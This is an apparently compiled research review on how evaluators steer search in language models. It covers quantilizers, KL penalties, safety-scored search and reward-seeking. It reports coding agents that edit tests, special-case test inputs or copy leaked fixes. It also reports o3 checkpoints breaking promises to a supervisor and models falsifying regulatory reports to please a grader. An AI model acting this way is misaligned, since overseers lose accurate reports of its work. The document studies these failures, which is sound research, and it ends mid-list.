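Suppose quality is scored from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a seemingly small error. Ignoring constant factors, the second part is then about 0.1 at N = 100, and at N = 10,000 it reaches 1, the whole scale. These are worst-case figures, but Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems where the loss does grow at this rate. The best N depends on the evaluator's error for the given prompt, which users normally don't know.

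### Unit tests and scores for unfinished answers

Many systems use a pass-or-fail check in place of a score, drawing answers until one passes and returning it. Suppose 20% of a model's programs for some task are correct and pass the tests, while 5% are wrong but pass anyway. The first program to pass is correct 80% of the time, however many attempts the system is allowed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on accuracy on two sets of programming problems, using the original tests as the check and a much more thorough set to determine which programs were correct.

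The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. As a result, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Extra attempts also go mostly to the harder problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though extra samples carried no penalty. For weak models it could be zero if the penalty for mistakes was large enough.

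*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) seems to report the opposite, that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks. Both findings can be true if the second is about how convincing a model's wrong answers are. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass. If all correct answers pass, about 17% of the weak model's passing answers are wrong, but only 2.4% of the strong model's are, even though the strong model's errors are harder to catch. The paper also warns that adding more language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to get through if they share blind spots, and it recommends measuring the checker's error rate again whenever the model changes.

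When an evaluator scores unfinished answers, small errors can also add up from step to step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters a, b and c at random and the search should return random strings that contain no c. With a perfect verifier, the search would produce a and b equally often. Suppose instead that the verifier overrates every unfinished string ending in a by 10%. The search then picks a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, the error adds only about 2.4 a's, which is hard to notice because the number of a's varies by about 5 by chance. Over 10,000 letters, it adds about 238 a's, nearly five times the normal chance variation, so the search almost never returns a string with a typical mix of a's and b's.

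Their remedy is to let the search go back. At each point it either adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's scores and the model's own probabilities. The search is more likely to take an overrated step, but the scores that follow are then low by comparison, so it is also more likely to erase that step. In the long run these effects cancel, and the finished answers appear in the right proportions. Going back can also help when a bad step lowers the verifier's score only one step later. The method did better than simpler ones on matching brackets and on writing test cases for Python programs. But it corrects errors only in the scores of unfinished answers, so if the final score is wrong, the search still aims for the wrong proportions.

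### Quantilizers

Another approach is to assume the evaluator will be wrong somewhere and limit how far the search may depart from the policy. The best-known version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), weighted by the base distribution.

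A quantilizer's expected cost is never more than 1/q times the expected cost of acting from the base distribution. This holds for any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to build into the evaluator. The bound holds because the top fraction q contains each action with at most its original probability, and picking only from that fraction multiplies the probability by 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves higher expected utility.

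Best-of-N has the same kind of limit, with N in place of 1/q. A bigger budget loosens the limit for best-of-N, but more samples only help a quantilizer locate the top fraction more precisely. In the rare-flaw example, a 0.1-quantilizer returns the flawed answer 1% of the time and has an average quality of about 1.2 at any large budget. A 0.01-quantilizer returns it 10% of the time but averages 1.4, because its other answers are better. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer returns only flawed answers.

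So the guarantee is weaker the more often the base distribution produces harmful behaviour. If a language model behaves harmfully once in 1,000 answers and the evaluator ranks that behaviour first, a 0.01-quantilizer does it one time in ten. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, explains the assumption using a teacher who writes the reward and also supplies the base distribution. The teacher may leave some failures out of the reward, but must not often commit them. A person's ordinary behaviour may meet that condition, but a language model trained on the internet may not, even after safety training.

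If losses are unbounded, the inequality still holds, but it may allow enormous losses because its limit is a multiple of the base distribution's expected loss. Suppose that one action in a million causes a loss of a billion. The base distribution's expected loss is then 1,000 per decision, yet someone who watched 10,000 decisions would have a 99% chance of seeing no loss. They would think the base distribution was safe, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise the expected loss to 100,000. If possible losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected loss is infinite and the inequality sets no limit.

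MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the limit applies only to a single choice. A search that quantilizes each of 20 reasoning steps with q = 0.1 could make a particular complete answer up to 10^20 times as likely, just as choosing among k candidates at every step allows a factor of k^T over T steps. To keep the factor to at most ten, the search would have to quantilize complete answers.

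### KL penalties and imitated policies

Developers more often penalise the KL divergence from the starting model. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the divergence measures the average departure from that model, and a system can concentrate that departure on a few answers. Best-of-100 sampling, for example, has a divergence of at most 3.6 nats and can raise the rate of a one-in-1,000 behaviour to at most 9.5%. A policy with the same 3.6-nat divergence can produce that behaviour about 62% of the time if it changes nothing except how likely the behaviour is.

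In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty affected the true score in the same way as stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers at the same distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the penalty's effect depends heavily on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough (a light tail), weakening the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real improvement, but if they are more common (a heavy tail), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they caution that future sources of reward may not be.

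Huang, Block and colleagues target the problem more directly with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of how much more likely an answer has become. The resulting search gives each answer a weight that rises linearly with its score above a cutoff and is zero below it. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength is 0.1, no answer becomes more than about eleven times as likely, even with unlimited samples. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate as N grew, but this method did not. Someone still has to choose the penalty strength, and the best choice depends on the evaluator's error, which is unknown.

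All these methods also assume that the policy itself can be trusted. But the policy is often trained to imitate a trusted person, and when it is unsure what the person would do, it gives some probability to actions they would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to the policy then fails to keep a system close to the person. If the policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 1 in 1,000 only because it is uncertain, a limit of 3.6 nats again lets the system take that action 62% of the time.

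The paper's solution is a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action less probability when it is uncertain and asks a person for help when too little probability is left. Its principle is "Don't do anything I might never do". Under the paper's assumptions, any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted person. However, there may be no useful policy that close, and the system may have to keep asking for help.

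### A fixed limit or a delay

In PUCT, the weight on the prior shrinks as the search grows, so a low prior only delays an overrated move. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the policy. This limit loosens as N grows, so it also only delays a bad answer.

A prior gives lasting protection only if its weight stays fixed as the number of simulations grows, and that weight has to suit the size of the evaluator's errors. KataGo's human-like mode, for example, multiplies each prior by exp(Q/λ), where λ sets the prior's weight. With λ fixed at 0.1, overrating a move by 0.2 makes its odds about 7 times too high, however many simulations the program runs. At λ = 0.02, the same error makes them about 22,000 times too high. If a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 looks 0.2 better than all the alternatives only because of this error, the program would play it less than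 once in 1,000 decisions at λ = 0.1, but about 69% of the time at λ = 0.02.

A delay can still help if something corrects the evaluator in the meantime. In some games, deeper search corrected KataGo's evaluation by finding the capture in time to avoid it. A thorough test suite or a person could correct the evaluation of a language model's answers before the system acts on them. If the search only draws more answers and scores them with the same evaluator, the low prior delays the bad answer but doesn't make it less likely to be chosen once it appears.

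## Do the evaluators used in reasoning search judge safety or only task success?

Most evaluators used in reasoning search judge only task success. They reward a correct answer, a program that passes its tests or a valid proof, and don't measure safety unless their training or checks include it. A smaller group scores safety directly, which can make a system safer than its language model alone.

### What each kind of evaluator rewards

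The step labels for a process reward model can come from people, who mark each step as right, wrong or unclear. They can also come from how often the language model reaches a correct ending from that step, as in Snell and colleagues' work.

Outcome-based labels and human labels can disagree about improper steps. Suppose a coding agent can either work out a bug fix itself, which leads to passing tests 40% of the time, or search the project's files for a leaked copy of the fix, which leads to passing tests 95% of the time. The second step gets an outcome-based label more than twice as high as the first. A human labeller might mark it as wrong, but only if the labelling instructions cover where a fix may come from or the labeller objects unprompted.

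Outcome verifiers judge the finished answer. In mathematics, the label usually records whether the final answer matches a reference answer, regardless of how the model reached it. For code, verifiers usually run unit tests, which check whether the program gives the expected results on chosen inputs.

A language model can also act as the judge. In the width-limited tree search of Xu and colleagues, Qwen3 models check their own reasoning by answering prompts such as "Is the existing reasoning correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of the model's reply, with a minus sign if the reply is "No", so a "No" with probability 0.8 scores −0.8. This prompt doesn't cover whether the answer could hurt anyone.

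Exact checkers, such as proof checkers, type checkers and constraint solvers, apply formal rules. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a search that uses an exact checker to colour the points of a graph. Its verifier "accepts a color when it differs from every assigned neighbor". The paper proves that if the checker is sound, the proposer eventually tries every legal option and the budget is large enough, the search never discards a valid solution and finds one if it exists. A solution is valid if the final check accepts it, so the guarantee covers harmful solutions as well as harmless ones.

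One example is a card game where the player must make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6. A correct solution is 6/(1 − 3/4). If the checker's author forgot to include the rule that every card must be used, the checker would also accept 6 × 4.

Leaving a rule out of the evaluator matters more when breaking that rule makes an answer more likely to pass. Suppose a hospital wants a program that retrieves patient records quickly, and the tests check the output and the speed but not whether the person asking may see the record. Say 10% of the model's programs skip the permission check, and 80% of those are fast enough to pass, compared with 20% of the programs that keep it. Then 31% of passing programs skip the check, so a search that returns the first passing program roughly triples the rate of this violation.

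### Coding agents that pass tests by improper means

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured such behaviour with coding tasks that no honest program can pass. They altered the tests in existing problems to contradict the written task. In one problem, the altered test expects 3 when the correct result is 2. Their main prompts told the agent to follow the written task and to stop and report faulty tests. Agents had up to ten submissions, with feedback on the tests they failed.

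GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software, but only 2.9% in a set based on LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems. In a second SWE-bench set, where the tests contradict each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others returned special results for the test inputs, or created objects that the program would treat as equal to any value.

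Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions:

| Change | Agent and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench set | 92% | 1% |
| Option to alert a person and stop | GPT-5, second SWE-bench set | 54% | 9% |
| Option to alert a person and stop | o3, second SWE-bench set | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions allowed | Average of all models, second SWE-bench set | 33% | 38% |

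The tests were equally easy to cheat in the first three comparisons, so the drop in cheating came from the agent's behaviour. Repeated sampling could undo much of that drop. No honest run can pass these tasks, so if 1% of independent runs cheat, a system that keeps starting new runs until one passes has a 63% chance of returning a cheating program within 100 runs. On an ordinary task, an honest solution might pass first. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

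Later measurements vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit 3,810 passing runs and counted a violation only when the record showed that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks.

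| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of these violations used solutions left in the project's version history. The models did not all have the same access to that history or to the internet, so the table isn't a fair ranking of their honesty. But the drop in violations from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is too large to be explained only by which tasks each model passed. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67%. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. An evaluator that checked only whether the tests passed would therefore have preferred the model that cheated more.

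Counting cheating as success can greatly distort a measurement of a model's ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers the higher estimate beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

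Better checks can close known loopholes, but Luo and colleagues found that blocking one recorded shortcut could leave the same information reachable by another route. They therefore ran new agents against each repair, and none of those attempts reached the protected information after the final repairs. Agents may still keep looking. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested on hard tasks kept looking for the answers after they had been removed.

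### Search with a safety score

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes safety in the reward of a tree search that produces training data. The model rates each of its finished answers for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, on scales from −1 to 1. The reward is S·H + 2S, or S·(H + 2). Since H + 2 is at least 1, answers rated safe always get a positive reward and those rated unsafe a negative one. For example, detailed instructions for a crime might have H = 0.9 and S = −0.8, for a reward of −2.32, while a refusal with H = −0.5 and S = 0.9 would get 1.35.

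This ordering doesn't hold for the steps leading to those answers, because MCTS averages the rewards found below each step. Suppose one step always leads to a safe but useless answer (reward 1). Another leads to an ideal answer (reward 3) 70% of the time and to the worst kind of unsafe answer (reward −3) the other 30%. The second step's average reward is 1.2, so the search eventually chooses it more often.

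Still, the method worked well in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is best. Training on reasoning examples written by GPT-4o raised this to 0.65, and three rounds of training on the search data raised it to 0.88. Beam search, guided by a process reward model trained on the same search trees, raised it to 0.94. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the proposer, and searching when answering added a smaller gain. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also rose slightly, from 85.6% to 87.6%.

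Another common approach subtracts a weighted safety cost from the task score, but a high enough task score can then outweigh the harm. With a weight of 1, an answer with a task score of 20 and a safety cost of 12 ranks above a harmless answer with a task score of 5. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, prevent this by giving each answer a fixed safety budget. Unsafe text uses up the budget, later text can't restore it, and an answer that exhausts it gets a large penalty whatever its task score. With a budget of 10, the first answer would get the penalty and the harmless one would rank higher.

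Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for their objective almost surely stays within the safety budget, provided that some policy can. However, a learned model sets the costs counted against that budget, so the guarantee does not cover harm that the model fails to detect. In their experiments, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget when the proposer was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% did when it was the safety-trained Beaver-7B.

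*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses search to defend a model under attack. The attacker supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, and Llama 3 8B continues from there. The evaluator in the standard searches is Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to recognise unsafe text. The paper's own search uses a version of this evaluator trained to score every possible next token in a single pass, which takes much less compute. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful requests when all the searches used the same amount of compute.

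| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the poor results of MCTS and beam search to the computation those methods use to score unfinished answers. Their own search used an evaluator that scored safety, and widening the search from 1 to 64 partial answers lowered the attack's success rate on the second set from 83% to 34%.

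The remaining failures could come from the model or the evaluator. The search considers only tokens to which the model assigns fairly high probability, so it may be unable to produce a refusal after a harmful opening. The evaluator was trained on Llama Guard's scores, including the mistaken ones. The answers were also limited to 32 tokens, too short to show whether a longer answer would have stayed safe.

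### How well general reward models recognise unsafe answers

General reward models, which developers train on preferences between answers, often learn something about safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested this with 450 prompts related to harmful uses. Each prompt came with one answer that did not comply and three that did, and the reward model had to score the one that did not comply highest. The leading models scored between 88% and 97%, compared with 25% for guessing, and almost all did better on safety than on mathematics.

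A large search is a harder test because it gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent, a model that ranks a refusal above three complying answers 97% of the time gets each comparison right about 99% of the time. With 99 complying answers, it would rank the refusal first only about 37% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because mistakes tend to cluster on particular prompts, but a score from sets of four answers still overstates how reliable the model would be in a larger search.

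*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested how reward models perform when their inputs change in realistic ways and found nearly all of them fragile on safety questions, including those from RewardBench 2. A process reward model trained only on mathematics would probably do worse, because its training data contains no examples of harmful requests or refusals.

### Does a safety-trained judge keep its dispositions?

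A safety-trained chat model used as a judge might mark harmful answers down even if nobody asks it to. Some of the results above support this. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as judges, chose the answer that did not comply on 90% and 88% of the safety items in RewardBench 2. In STAIR, Llama's ratings of its own answers were good enough to make it much safer, so a model can recognise unsafe answers that it would still sometimes give.

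STAIR prompts the model to rate safety. By contrast, a judge prompted only to check whether the reasoning is correct can correctly answer yes for a sound plan to do something harmful. The model may have been trained to refuse to write such a plan, but the program reads only its yes or no.

A weak inherited preference for harmless answers could still matter when candidates are otherwise equal. Suppose a judge would give two answers a "Yes" probability of 0.95, but this preference lowers the harmful one to 0.93. The search then picks the harmless answer every time. If the harmful answer is more convincing and would otherwise score 0.99, the same reduction leaves it at 0.97, and the search picks it instead.

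Models also may not regard a shortcut as wrong. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because a model might judge another model's answer more strictly than its own conduct. But in many reasoning searches the same model proposes and judges, so a misunderstanding about what is allowed could affect both roles.

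Judges do better when they are told what to look for, though not always well enough. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language models monitoring for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. Luo and colleagues' audit matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where two people had agreed. A more direct test of whether judges inherit the effects of safety training would be to give the same candidate answers and correctness prompt to a safety-trained judge and to its version before safety training, then compare which answers they choose.

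### Are task-only evaluators harmless in narrow domains?

The case for judging only task success is strongest in formal mathematics, where a correct answer is unlikely to be harmful. If the checker is sound and the formal statement matches the theorem the user wants, any proof the checker accepts is a good result, however strange its steps.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) seems to support this. It found no cheating on a task based on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, but flagged most runs on BFCL, which tests how models call software functions. However, the agents were not simply solving contest problems, because they could write training data and evaluate their results repeatedly. The paper attributes the difference to how much opportunity each task leaves for shortcuts. For two of the models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 of 24 instances of cheating involved writing training data from the test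 items. A mathematics task with the same opportunity might have produced the same behaviour.

Short programming problems are a narrow domain too, and on one set of them GPT-5's cheating rate was 1% with one prompt and 92% with another. An evaluator that checks only whether programs pass the tests accepts the cheating programs under either prompt.

A narrow domain can also contain correct answers that are harmful. A chemistry evaluator that checks only whether each reaction works would accept a route to a nerve agent as readily as a route to a medicine. A search that can run code or change files while it looks for an answer can do damage even when the final answer is only a proof. A task-only evaluator is safe only when its checks capture what the user wants, correct answers are harmless, and the search can't affect anything else while it runs.

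## Where is the evaluator in reasoning models that run no explicit tree search?

In best-of-N or tree search, the evaluator is a separate component, such as a test suite or a reward model. Many reasoning models instead write a single long chain of thought in which they try an approach, check it, drop it and try another, all with the same weights. The grader that scored the model's answers during training no longer runs when someone uses the model.

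### Search within one chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this behaviour can develop. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its answers grew longer, and it began to reconsider its own steps. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model squared the equation twice, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again from the original equation.

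The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, generated an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on 366 competition problems and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, which mostly answers directly, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

These reasoning models check a step by writing more text. When a model writes that a step is wrong, it becomes more likely to switch to a new approach. No program compares scores or counts visits. The abandoned attempt stays in the context and can influence later attempts, whereas a branch in a tree search contains no text from the branches beside it.

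Such a check can still serve as an evaluator. Suppose a model's attempts are right 60% of the time. Its check rejects 70% of wrong attempts and 10% of right ones, and the model makes a fresh attempt after each rejection. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 82% of its final answers are right. If the check rejected right and wrong attempts equally often, accuracy would stay at 60% no matter how many attempts the model made.

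### Why DeepSeek set tree search aside

Guo and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaGo's approach. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps, used MCTS with a pre-trained value model to find answers to training questions, trained both models on the results, and repeated the cycle.

Text branches far more than a board game, so the researchers limited the number of continuations from each point, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre line. The quality of the text also depended on the value model, which guided every step, and they found it hard to train one that judged individual steps well. These problems made it hard to reproduce the self-play loop that improved AlphaGo Zero.

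They rejected process reward models for other reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale. The model can also learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes more compute.

Guo and colleagues could not improve the model repeatedly through its own searches, but they write that MCTS can improve answers when it has a pre-trained value model, and that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers. Their claim is narrower than the conclusion some readers draw from these failures, that tree search does not work for language models. AlphaProof's success shows that a learned value estimate can be useful in a language where a program checks every step.

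### Training without a value network

DeepSeek's training method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Simple rules then score them, mainly by comparing the final answer with a reference or running the code against tests. Each answer receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

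With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, if four of the 16 answers are correct, each gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 receive the same reward, the group provides no signal about which answers to prefer.

Other methods train a value network to predict the expected reward partway through an answer. Guo and colleagues point out that this is especially hard for long chains of reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it has written so far. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward, which is a rough estimate of the current policy's success rate on the question. This is also a value estimate, but it applies only to the start of the answer, and training discards it after the update.

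Each answer gets a single advantage, so a wrong turn and the recovery from it receive the same credit if the final answer is correct. Training can therefore reinforce backtracking without anyone labelling it as useful, but it can also reinforce bad habits that happen to appear in correct answers.

GRPO penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence, but this does not tie the policy to its starting point. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps during R1-Zero's 10,400-step training run.

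DeepSeek-R1's designers added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead DeepSeek-R1 to exploit the reward models' errors.

Graders now do much more of this selection. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning overall uses more compute than pre-training. One model, Beam, was pre-trained on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, with more than 100 million sampled attempts.

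### Do a model's self-checks guide its answers?

DeepSeek-R1's results on AIME 2024 give a rough idea of how much its self-checks miss. A single chain gave the right answer 79.8% of the time, while at least one of 64 chains was right on 90% of the problems. A majority vote scored 86.7%, closing about two thirds of that gap, although a vote counts answers without assessing the reasoning. The model's checks within a chain were therefore less reliable than agreement between chains.

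Voting helped GPT-4o much less, raising its score from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 samples. Guo and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's inability to backtrack and correct itself. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-checks.

DeepSeek's vote was a laboratory test, but some products also run several lines of reasoning in parallel, including Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, both released in August 2025. Google and OpenAI did not explain in their launch announcements how these systems arrive at a final answer. They could use a vote, a separate scorer or the model's own comparison of the attempts, and each would put the evaluator in a different place.

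Researchers have also looked for evaluation inside the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, the Anthropic researchers found that the model represented easily exploited training environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When they altered the activations to work against the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

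This is causal evidence that an internal judgement can guide a model's actions, but the judgement is about the grader, not about whether a reasoning step is correct. Researchers could test self-checks directly by inserting an error into a half-finished chain of reasoning, or by altering the activations that track correctness, and seeing whether the final answer changes.

The written checks may also leave out part of the evaluation. On tests designed to reveal attention to graders, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (saved versions from different points in training) wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least some cases, the model acted on the grader's presumed preferences without writing about the grader.

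### Does the model still follow its grader?

Training can leave a grader's preferences in a policy in two ways. The model may acquire habits, such as always handling errors in a certain style, that no longer depend on any grader. Or it may learn to predict what a grader would reward and act on that prediction, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two can look identical in ordinary use, but only reward-seeking behaviour should change if someone changes the model's beliefs about the grader.

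Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this with two copies of the same model. They trained each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy uses the grader's style than the second copy uses that same style:

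gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

The conflict between the two parties matters because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, the models inferred that the others shared it. A change in style could therefore have been an attempt to please the user. The documents also did not describe how AI models behave, since a model might imitate such a description.

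The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, each model consistently favoured the party it had learned to please. The researchers then tested checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints favoured the grader more as training went on. Gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

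In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint broke far fewer promises under both conditions than it had before training on any documents. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general. Training that changes the model's beliefs also changes the weights it uses to propose actions, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the evaluator. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

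A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. It also describes models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one based on gpt-oss-120b, but changed far less for a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5.

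The effect may not appear in every reasoning model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too small or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or the o3 result may depend on details of that run.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewards directly

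A trait can become more common because it tends to appear in rewarded answers, even if the grader never checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track selection. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w, with an average of 1, the change in a trait's average level is

change in trait = covariance of w and the trait

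The paper tested the idea on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality score. GRPO made traits more common if they correlated positively with quality and rarer if they correlated negatively, although the reward function did not include any of them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change the pressure that produces a bad trait.

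*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely. A simple example shows why variety could matter. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. In every environment, 60% of these answers earn a reward, compared with 40% of the rest. If training on one environment keeps only the rewarded answers, the share that reason about the grader rises to 27%. More training on the same environment doesn't raise this share further, because every remaining answer is already rewarded.

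Now suppose the model moves through a series of new environments where its earlier solutions no longer help but reasoning about the grader still does. Each environment multiplies the odds of that reasoning by 1.5. The share of answers that use it reaches 56% after four environments and 94% after ten. Even if only one answer in a million used it at first, a majority would after 35 environments.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL* too, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed. The example above assumes that reasoning about graders transfers easily between environments and that useful skills transfer less well. If a model can learn an equally general habit of doing what the user intends, and graders reward that habit as often as reward-seeking, variety gives reward-seeking no special advantage.

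### What remains of policy and value

For a model that writes a single chain, the prior can still mean the probability of an answer before the model has evaluated it. One could measure this by making the model answer immediately, then compare it with the probability after a long chain of thought. The number of thinking tokens would serve as the search budget. But no formula like PUCT specifies how quickly the model's checks should outweigh its first guess, and there are no visit counts to show which of the two determined the answer.

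The N-fold bound still applies to choosing among whole chains, but it doesn't limit how much more likely reasoning within a chain can make a result than if the model answered immediately. A model that would guess the right result once in 1,000 attempts may find it almost every time by working it out. Similarly, a model that would rarely propose a harmful plan immediately could reach it reliably by reasoning about what its grader rewards.

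Only a weaker form of the swap test works in these models. Researchers can change the model's beliefs about its grader or alter the activations that represent the grader, but they cannot replace the evaluator without changing the policy.

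## Do a model's trained dispositions still govern a system that searches with it?

Developers give a language model dispositions such as honesty by changing the probabilities it assigns to different texts. If a search uses the model only to propose candidate answers, a separate evaluator, which that training did not change, picks among them. There is one argument that the model's dispositions still govern such a system and another that they do not.

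The inheritance argument holds that they carry over to the whole system:

1. Training has made the model's proposals acceptable.
2. The system can take only actions that the model proposes.
3. Choosing among acceptable proposals always gives an acceptable action.

The selection argument holds that search weakens them:

1. A search returns whatever its evaluator scores highest among the candidates it examines.
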